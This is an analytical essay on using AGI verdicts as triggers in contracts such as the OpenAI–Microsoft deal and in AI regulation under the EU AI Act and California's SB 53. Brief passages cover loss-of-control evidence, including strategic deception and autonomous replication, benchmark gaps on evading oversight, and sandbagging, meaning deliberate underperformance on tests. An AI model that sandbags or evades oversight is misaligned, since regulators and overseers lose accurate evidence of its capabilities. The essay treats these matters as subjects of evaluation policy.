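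The current terms leave nothing obvious for an AGI verdict to change. The revenue share now has an end date and a cap, Microsoft has already given up exclusivity, and OpenAI said it was winding down the transfer of frontier research, except for what Microsoft needs to sell products. When Brockman said in September 2026 that he thought AGI had arrived, his remark had no known effect on the payments. Under the earlier October terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, with about a fifth of OpenAI's revenue at stake.

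### A large payment on a small difference

Suppose one company must pay another $10 billion if a system scores at least 50 on a test, and a single run has a standard error of 4 points. A system with a true score of 49 doesn't qualify, but it has a 40% chance of passing. If the developer trains it for the test and raises its true score by one point, the chance rises to 50%, which is worth about $1 billion on average. The same improvement in a system at 42 is worth only about $170 million. The incentive to train for the test is strongest near the threshold, where passing and failing systems are almost identical.

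How a developer could influence the verdict depends on the measure. Under a test based on past profits, it could cut research spending to reach the target sooner. If a panel decides, it could choose when to declare AGI and which demonstrations to show. The other party to the contract could try to prevent a positive verdict, for example by delaying computing power that the developer needs.

Vague wording can also lead to a long dispute. Reuters compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay insurers and other companies after disasters such as hurricanes. After a 2008 hurricane, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what one bond covered. Later bonds have tended to use triggers that are easier to observe, such as the wind speed at a named location.

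### How the credit-swap market decides

In a credit default swap, one party pays regular premiums and the other compensates it if a borrower defaults. Many contracts can refer to the same borrower, so a market committee gives one verdict for all of them. These committees' procedures are much more explicit than what the companies published about the AGI panel.

| Feature | Credit-swap committee | OpenAI's expert panel |
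|---|---|---|
| Question | Has a defined credit event occurred? | Is OpenAI's declaration of AGI correct? |
| Members | Up to ten dealers and five investors | Independent experts, unnamed |
| Vote | At least 80% must agree | Not published |
| Outside review | Three reviewers if the vote falls short | Not published |

A verdict needs 80% of the votes, or 12 on a full committee of 15, so the ten dealers can't decide alone. If no answer gets 80%, three outside reviewers consider the question. They must be unanimous to overturn an answer that more than 60% of the committee supported. Otherwise, two of the three can decide.

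Committee members may gain or lose from the verdict, so in one respect they are less independent than OpenAI's panel was meant to be. The narrow question limits how much this matters. For a missed payment, members apply the standard terms to decide whether the borrower failed to pay at least $1 million when it was due, after any grace period. The bond's documents give the amount and the date, and payment records show whether the money arrived. Members can disagree about what makes a company creditworthy and still give the same answer. An AGI panel has no due date or payment record to consult, so its members' theories of intelligence could determine their votes.

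Even a missed payment can be arranged deliberately. In 2018, the American homebuilder Hovnanian agreed to skip an interest payment on bonds held by its own subsidiary, in exchange for cheap financing from an investment firm that owned swaps on its debt. The parties to the resulting dispute settled before the missed payment became a credit event. In 2019, the industry changed its standard definitions so that a missed payment generally counts only if it results from, or leads to, a decline in the borrower's financial condition. That made the trigger harder to manipulate, but the committees now also have to judge whether the missed payment is linked to such a decline, which they can't determine from payment records alone.

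### Contracts that need less from a verdict

A fixed date is the easiest trigger to check, and the April 2026 amendment uses dates for both the payments and the licence. But fixed dates can't adjust if the technology develops much faster or more slowly than expected. The October 2025 terms for research methods were a compromise, with access ending in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. Verification at the start of 2027 would have ended Microsoft's access about four years early, but verification at the end of 2029 would have ended it only about one year early, so there would have been less to gain from manipulating the verdict as the date approached.

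Parties can also use a measurable milestone. Reuters gives the example of biotech mergers, in which part of the price may depend on whether the US drug regulator approves a treatment by a certain date. Similarly, under the October terms between OpenAI and Microsoft, if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, the models would be subject to compute thresholds. People can check these thresholds without agreeing on what intelligence is. Such triggers still carry basis risk, because a smaller model may be more capable than a very large one.

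Amazon's investment in OpenAI has one observable trigger and one hidden one. GeekWire found in the regulatory filings that Amazon must invest another $35 billion if OpenAI starts the process of going public or reaches a milestone that the public version leaves out. The commitment expires at the end of 2028. During negotiations, The Information reported that the money might depend on an AGI milestone, but Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to The Standard. Altman has since said, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." Taken literally, his statement rules out another clause like Microsoft's, but not a payment that starts at AGI.

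Graduated payments make a contract depend less on small differences. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a warrant that gives the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation additional shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The number of shares grows with how far the price is above that level, so the foundation receives few if the price barely exceeds it.

In the $10 billion example, the payment could instead rise by $500 million per point, from nothing at a score of 40 to the full amount at 60. For the system with a true score of 49, the average payment would be $4.5 billion, close to the $4 billion under the single threshold. Chance would matter much less, because the standard deviation of the payment would fall from $4.9 billion to $2 billion. The developer would still gain $500 million for each point added by training for the test. Under the single threshold, a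 point is worth twice as much to a system just below the threshold, but only about a third as much to a system at 42.

If the parties want a verdict on AGI, they can name a scheme and freeze its version and test conditions before anyone knows the results. Naming only the test isn't enough, because with a threshold of 80% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra's best result would fail under the Standard harness and pass under OpenAI's adapter. The contract should also specify the harness, the reasoning effort, the spending limit, the number of runs, the scoring formula and who runs the test. For Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-ability score, it would also need to list the tests, since their scheme lets the grader choose them.

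The parties should agree on a margin for error. Averaging four runs reduces a standard error of 4 points to 2. If the threshold is 50 and the parties want a system with a true score of exactly 50 to have only a 5% chance of passing, they must require an average of about 53.3. A system with a true score of 52 would then fail about 74% of the time. A larger margin protects the party that would pay but makes it more likely that the other is wrongly denied payment, so the parties should negotiate its size along with the price.

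A frozen test can also go out of date if its tasks leak into training data or every new system passes it. An independent tester could keep the tasks private and replace any that leak with new ones that people find equally difficult. The contract also needs a fallback date. If nobody can run a meaningful version of the test by then, a fixed payment would fall due or the rights in question would end.

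## What a regulator can rest on a placement

A verdict in a contract usually decides one payment, but a regulator could respond to the same verdict by requiring a short report, ordering a round of outside tests or banning sales. These responses need very different amounts of evidence, so whether a placement is good enough depends on what the regulator plans to do with it.

### How sure a regulator must be

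Suppose a regulator thinks there is a probability *p* that a new model is dangerous in some specific way, such as being able to carry out large cyberattacks. If she acts and the model is safe, people pay for the action and get nothing in return (the false-alarm cost). If she waits and the model is dangerous, they suffer harm that the action would have prevented (the miss cost). Acting is better on average when

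*p* × miss cost > (1 − *p*) × false-alarm cost

Solving for *p* gives the action threshold:

*p* > false-alarm cost / (false-alarm cost + miss cost)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should act when the probability that a model is dangerous exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. This means acting against some models that are probably safe.

Each step has its own threshold, because the miss cost includes only the harm that step would prevent. The costs in this example are invented.

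| Step | Cost if the model is safe | Harm prevented if it is dangerous | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reports its test results | $1 million | $49 million | 2% |
| Outsiders test the model before release | $10 million | $90 million | 10% |
| Developer withdraws the model from sale | $300 million | $100 million | 75% |

A regulator who starts at 5% and then sees a positive placement with a likelihood ratio of 4 ends up at about 17%. That is high enough to justify outside tests but far too low to justify a withdrawal. The initial 5% was already enough to ask for a report, which might provide better evidence for the next decision. The regulator can also lift a reporting duty that proves pointless, whereas a company may never win back the customers it lost during a withdrawal.

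The formula can't determine how bad a miss would be compared with a false alarm. If a miss could be 10,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and almost any model would exceed it. People who agree on how dangerous a model probably is may therefore still disagree about whether to restrict it, because they disagree about how bad the worst outcome would be or how much a restriction would help.

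Evidence about loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system, shows why cheap steps matter. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication on whether each measured the property it claimed to measure, covered it fully, and would apply outside the laboratory. No study did well on the last criterion, and they judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. A regulator can't put that phrase straight into the formula, because it is a grade of the evidence and not a probability.

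Uuk and colleagues recommend investing in better evaluations, which roughly follows from the formula when evidence is weak and a miss could be irreversible. They also note that a realistic test of the most dangerous properties may be too dangerous to run, so a regulator who demands strong evidence before taking any step could wait forever. Their review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it may understate the evidence about newer ones.

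### Three rules for conflicting verdicts

Suppose three schemes have each assessed the model. Each flags 70% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. The regulator could act when any scheme flags the model, when a majority do, or only when all three do.

| Rule | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 97% | 27% |
| Majority | 78% | 3% |
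| All three | 34% | 0.1% |

The any-of rule misses a dangerous model only if all three schemes miss it, which happens 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the time. The all-of rule flags a safe model only if all three schemes wrongly flag it, which happens 0.1³, or 0.1%, of the time.

The best rule depends on the regulatory step, so a regulator can use a different rule for each. If 10% of such models are dangerous, the chance that a given model is dangerous is 8% with one flag out of three, 64% with two, and 97% with three. Under the thresholds in the first table, one flag would justify a report, two would justify outside tests, and three would justify a withdrawal.

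The rules differ less when the schemes share errors. Suppose that half the time, the three schemes give the same verdict because they rely on the same benchmark, and otherwise they are independent. The any-of rule then flags 84% of dangerous models and 19% of safe ones, and the all-of rule flags 52% and 5%. The all-of rule's false alarms are about fifty times as common as under full independence, and three flags now imply only a 53% chance of danger. That is too low to justify the withdrawal, even though the regulator sees the same three verdicts as before. If the schemes always agreed, every rule would flag 70% and 10%, and the second and third schemes would add no information.

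The regulator also has to fix the list of schemes in advance. With ten independent schemes of the same quality, an any-of rule would flag 65% of safe models. Under an all-of rule, a developer could avoid a flag by having its model do badly on just one test.

The 70% and 10% are invented, since AGI schemes have no measured error rates. Even a scheme that detects broad human-level ability fairly well could be poor at detecting a model that helps people make weapons.

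### Credit ratings in bank regulation

Bank regulators have dealt with conflicting private verdicts for decades. Basel II, an international framework published in 2004, let banks use credit ratings to determine how much capital to hold against a loan. A worse rating gave the loan a higher "risk weight", which required more capital. If two agencies' ratings implied different weights, the bank had to use the higher one. If there were three or more ratings, the bank had to use the higher of the two lowest weights.

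With two ratings, this works like an any-of rule, because either agency can raise the requirement. With three, the middle rating decides, as under a majority rule. With five, two favourable ratings are enough for a low requirement, even if the other three agencies think the borrower is in trouble. A similar rule for AI would reward a developer for commissioning more assessments. Basel II tried to prevent the equivalent among banks by requiring them to use their chosen agencies consistently instead of picking the best rating for each loan.

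Many highly rated mortgage securities suffered heavy losses in the 2008 financial crisis. Two years later, in Section 939A of the Dodd–Frank Act, the US Congress told federal agencies to stop relying on credit ratings in their rules and use other standards of creditworthiness instead.

The agencies replaced ratings in several ways. A national bank buying a bond now has to judge for itself whether the issuer has adequate capacity to meet its commitments. It can still look at ratings, but it can't let them replace its own analysis. For securitised debt, the 2013 capital rules used a formula based on the underlying loans. They gave most corporate loans the same risk weight of 100%.

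Each substitute has drawbacks. Requiring banks to do more analysis burdens small banks more heavily, and two banks may reach different conclusions about the same bond. A flat weight is easy to apply and hard to manipulate, but it ignores real differences in risk. Under Basel II's rating-based weights and its 8% capital requirement, a bank needed $1.60 of capital for a $100 loan to a company with the highest rating and $12 for a loan to one with a very low rating. With a flat weight of 100%, it needs $8 for either.

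A law that named one AGI scheme would give the scheme's publisher some of the power that rating agencies had. Aguilera Briones uses the term "definitional sovereignty" for a public institution's ability to contest, certify and revise a definition it adopts from outside. Without that ability, a regulator that wrote a private scheme into law would have to either follow every change the publisher made or keep enforcing an old edition after everyone else had abandoned it.

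### What AI laws use as triggers

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that could spread widely and affect public health, safety, rights or society. *Article 51*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, puts a model in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes a model has these if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

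High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition compares a model with other models, not with people, so a model could qualify while lacking many human abilities. A model that equalled an educated adult at everything could still fall short if the most advanced models were far more capable. An AGI placement therefore can't settle by itself whether a model meets the legal definition.

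Compute is a useful measure because developers can count it before anyone has agreed on a test. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, which explains the law's reasoning, compute is one of the relevant approximations for capability, and the threshold is expected to change as training becomes more efficient. The European Commission says in a Q&A that it could adjust the number or add other thresholds. Until it does, a developer that achieves the same capability with less compute can stay below the threshold.

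Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, a law firm's copy of the text, describes how a provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument insufficiently supported, the model stays in the class. The crude trigger therefore makes the provider, which knows the model best, produce evidence first.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists the seven criteria that it must take into account:

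- the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training)
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training compute
- the types of input and output
- benchmarks and evaluations of capability
- reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

An AGI placement could count under the annex's fifth criterion, which mentions adaptability to new tasks and autonomy. A strong result on ARC-AGI-3, for example, would be relevant to adaptability but much less relevant to the size of the market. The annex gives no weights or passing score, so the Commission can respond to an unusual model, but a provider can't calculate the Commission's decision in advance.

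California's law also starts from compute. SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore presumed to pose a systemic risk in the EU but is not a frontier model under California's law. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), certain developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents.

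These duties mostly involve disclosure, so a trigger that is often wrong about danger can be good enough for them, though it would be a much worse basis for a ban. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) also includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed. A compute threshold could miss those models.

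The US executive order of 29 September 2026 uses the word "superintelligence" but adds no capability test, because for now it gives the word the existing legal meaning of "artificial intelligence". Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence the same day. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. Neither document creates a legal duty that begins when a model reaches a given AGI level.

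### Company thresholds for single hazards

AI companies' own safety rules more often use thresholds for particular dangers. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named Astra its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, and gave only a small group of testers access to its full cyber capabilities. People disagreed a lot about whether Astra was AGI, but OpenAI's decision didn't depend on the answer.

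Anthropic uses two thresholds for the danger from chemical and biological weapons alone, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, the company judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but said that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A single level for "biological risk" would obscure both findings, and a general AGI level would hide them.

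Thresholds like these help identify what to restrict, which a verdict of "AGI" does not. If a model is dangerous because of its cyber skills, the company can restrict those and still let people use it to translate letters. But the company writes the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and loses sales if the model crosses the threshold. An outside assessor could remove some of that conflict of interest without replacing the threshold.

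### What public benchmarks cover

Rules aimed at specific hazards need tests for those hazards. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked whether common public benchmarks provide them. It compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the capabilities and behavioural tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how providers can meet the AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models. A language model labelled the questions, after its labels for a sample of 597 had agreed fairly well with experts' labels (κ = 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies).

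| What a question tests | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 |

Only 844 questions, or 0.4%, related to loss of control, and 813 of those concerned misalignment with human intent. Most of the 813 tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. A model that knows ethical theory might still resist being switched off, so the number of useful questions is probably closer to the remaining 31.

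The large coverage figures also mean less than they appear to. Prandi and colleagues found that one general-knowledge benchmark supplied most of the hallucination questions, because the labelling treated a wrong factual answer as a hallucination. This also helps explain why harmful manipulation appeared to have 88.2% coverage, even though a wrong factual answer isn't necessarily an attempt to manipulate.

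Caban repeats the zeros as a finding about "the entire public benchmark corpus", but the study covered only six benchmarks. It left out coding tests, which could have provided some evidence about automated AI research. The experts' sample probably contained few, if any, questions on the capabilities that received zeros, so it couldn't show how reliably the labelling model would recognise such questions. Companies also run confidential specialised tests. The study is strong evidence that a good score on these six benchmarks reveals little about loss of control, but it only weakly supports the claim that no test for loss of control exists.

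Newer work has collected more relevant tests. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, used 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks to score 18 models on the four risks the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They reworded each item in several ways and placed it in a simulated work setting, partly because models may have seen the original during training. Coverage is still uneven, and they don't present the scores as a measure of legal compliance.

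When Emmerson and colleagues counted only a model's worst response to each item, scores fell by 14 to 37 points. This is stricter than averaging because one bad response determines the item's score, so chance contributes to the fall. If a model answered safely 90% of the time under each of five independent conditions, it would be safe under all five only 59% of the time, a drop of 31 points even though no condition was harder than another. A regulator worried about an attacker who can keep trying may still want the worst-case score.

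The automated graders agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, with κ between 0.78 and 0.82. This range is borderline for Caban's minimum of 0.80 for compliance decisions, which uses a related measure, but above the 0.70 that Caban proposes for scoring safety. In a sample check, one person judged that 83% of the altered items still tested the original harm. Only 10 of 21 people who tried the dashboard said they understood what the scores don't represent, which is a bad sign for anyone who plans to write a letter grade into a rule.

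### The case for a general level

A general score is still attractive to regulators because it is simple and applies to every model. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose one in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, an external study for the European Commission's research service. The score would combine benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding, with weights from principal component analysis, the method researchers use to look for a general factor. A model would have high-impact capabilities if its score reached that of a reference model chosen by the enforcement authority. The study uses GPT-4o as an example reference model.

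The score reflects what a model can do, so it captures improvements from better training data that don't show up in a count of operations. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose saving money by excluding models that do badly on individual benchmarks before running the remaining benchmarks. They also propose updating the tests and the threshold every six months. They acknowledge that the factors can change with the choice of models and benchmarks, and say that any policy should allow for better methods.

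A legal trigger may also make a developer want a low score, because reaching the level brings new duties, whereas most contracts reward a high score. The proposal includes measures against sandbagging, which is deliberately underperforming on a test. Sandbagging is a particular problem for a general score because a developer can choose which benchmarks to underperform on and needs to lose only enough points to stay below the threshold.

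The best argument for using a general level is that it can prompt regulators to look for hazards nobody has listed. Regulators can write a test for a danger they have thought of, but a model much more capable than its predecessors may be able to do something they haven't thought of. If greater general ability tends to bring new abilities, a high score is a reason to look for them.

Vanschoren (2025) argues in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that high capability isn't the same as high risk. A model with a mediocre general score might still be able to help someone make a biological weapon, and a test of general reasoning wouldn't reveal that ability. Vanschoren also warns that an overly broad classification burdens small companies, while an overly narrow one leaves serious dangers unaddressed.

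How much general capability should count is partly a choice about values. The dashboard by Emmerson and colleagues makes this explicit by combining a safety score *s* with a capability score *c*:

combined score = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

A higher combined score means less risk, but the user chooses the weight *w*, so the same test results can rank two models differently. Suppose one model scores 80 for safety and 60 for capability, and another scores 60 and 20. If *w* is 0, only safety counts and the first model ranks higher, by 80 to 60. If *w* is 0.5, the second ranks higher, by 69 to 57, because its lower capability means it could do less damage if it misbehaved.

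Vanschoren would use a general score as the first stage of a longer process. Every model would undergo cheap capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceed a threshold or show warning signs, and any model intended for a sensitive field such as medical diagnosis, would then undergo expensive tests for particular hazards.

Testing in two stages saves money, but either stage can miss a dangerous model. If the first stage sends 90% of dangerous models to the second, and the second detects 80% of those, the process catches only 72%. As with an all-of rule, a model must be flagged twice. The red flags and the exception for sensitive fields reduce this problem because they give a dangerous model more than one route to the second stage. The first stage should also have a low threshold, since a false alarm there leads only to further tests.

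According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's Code of Practice requires providers always to assess four specified risks and to look for other systemic risks that could arise from their model's capabilities and likely uses. A high general placement could reasonably determine how long and how widely a provider searches for those other risks. If the search finds one, the regulator needs a test for that risk before deciding on anything as drastic as a withdrawal.
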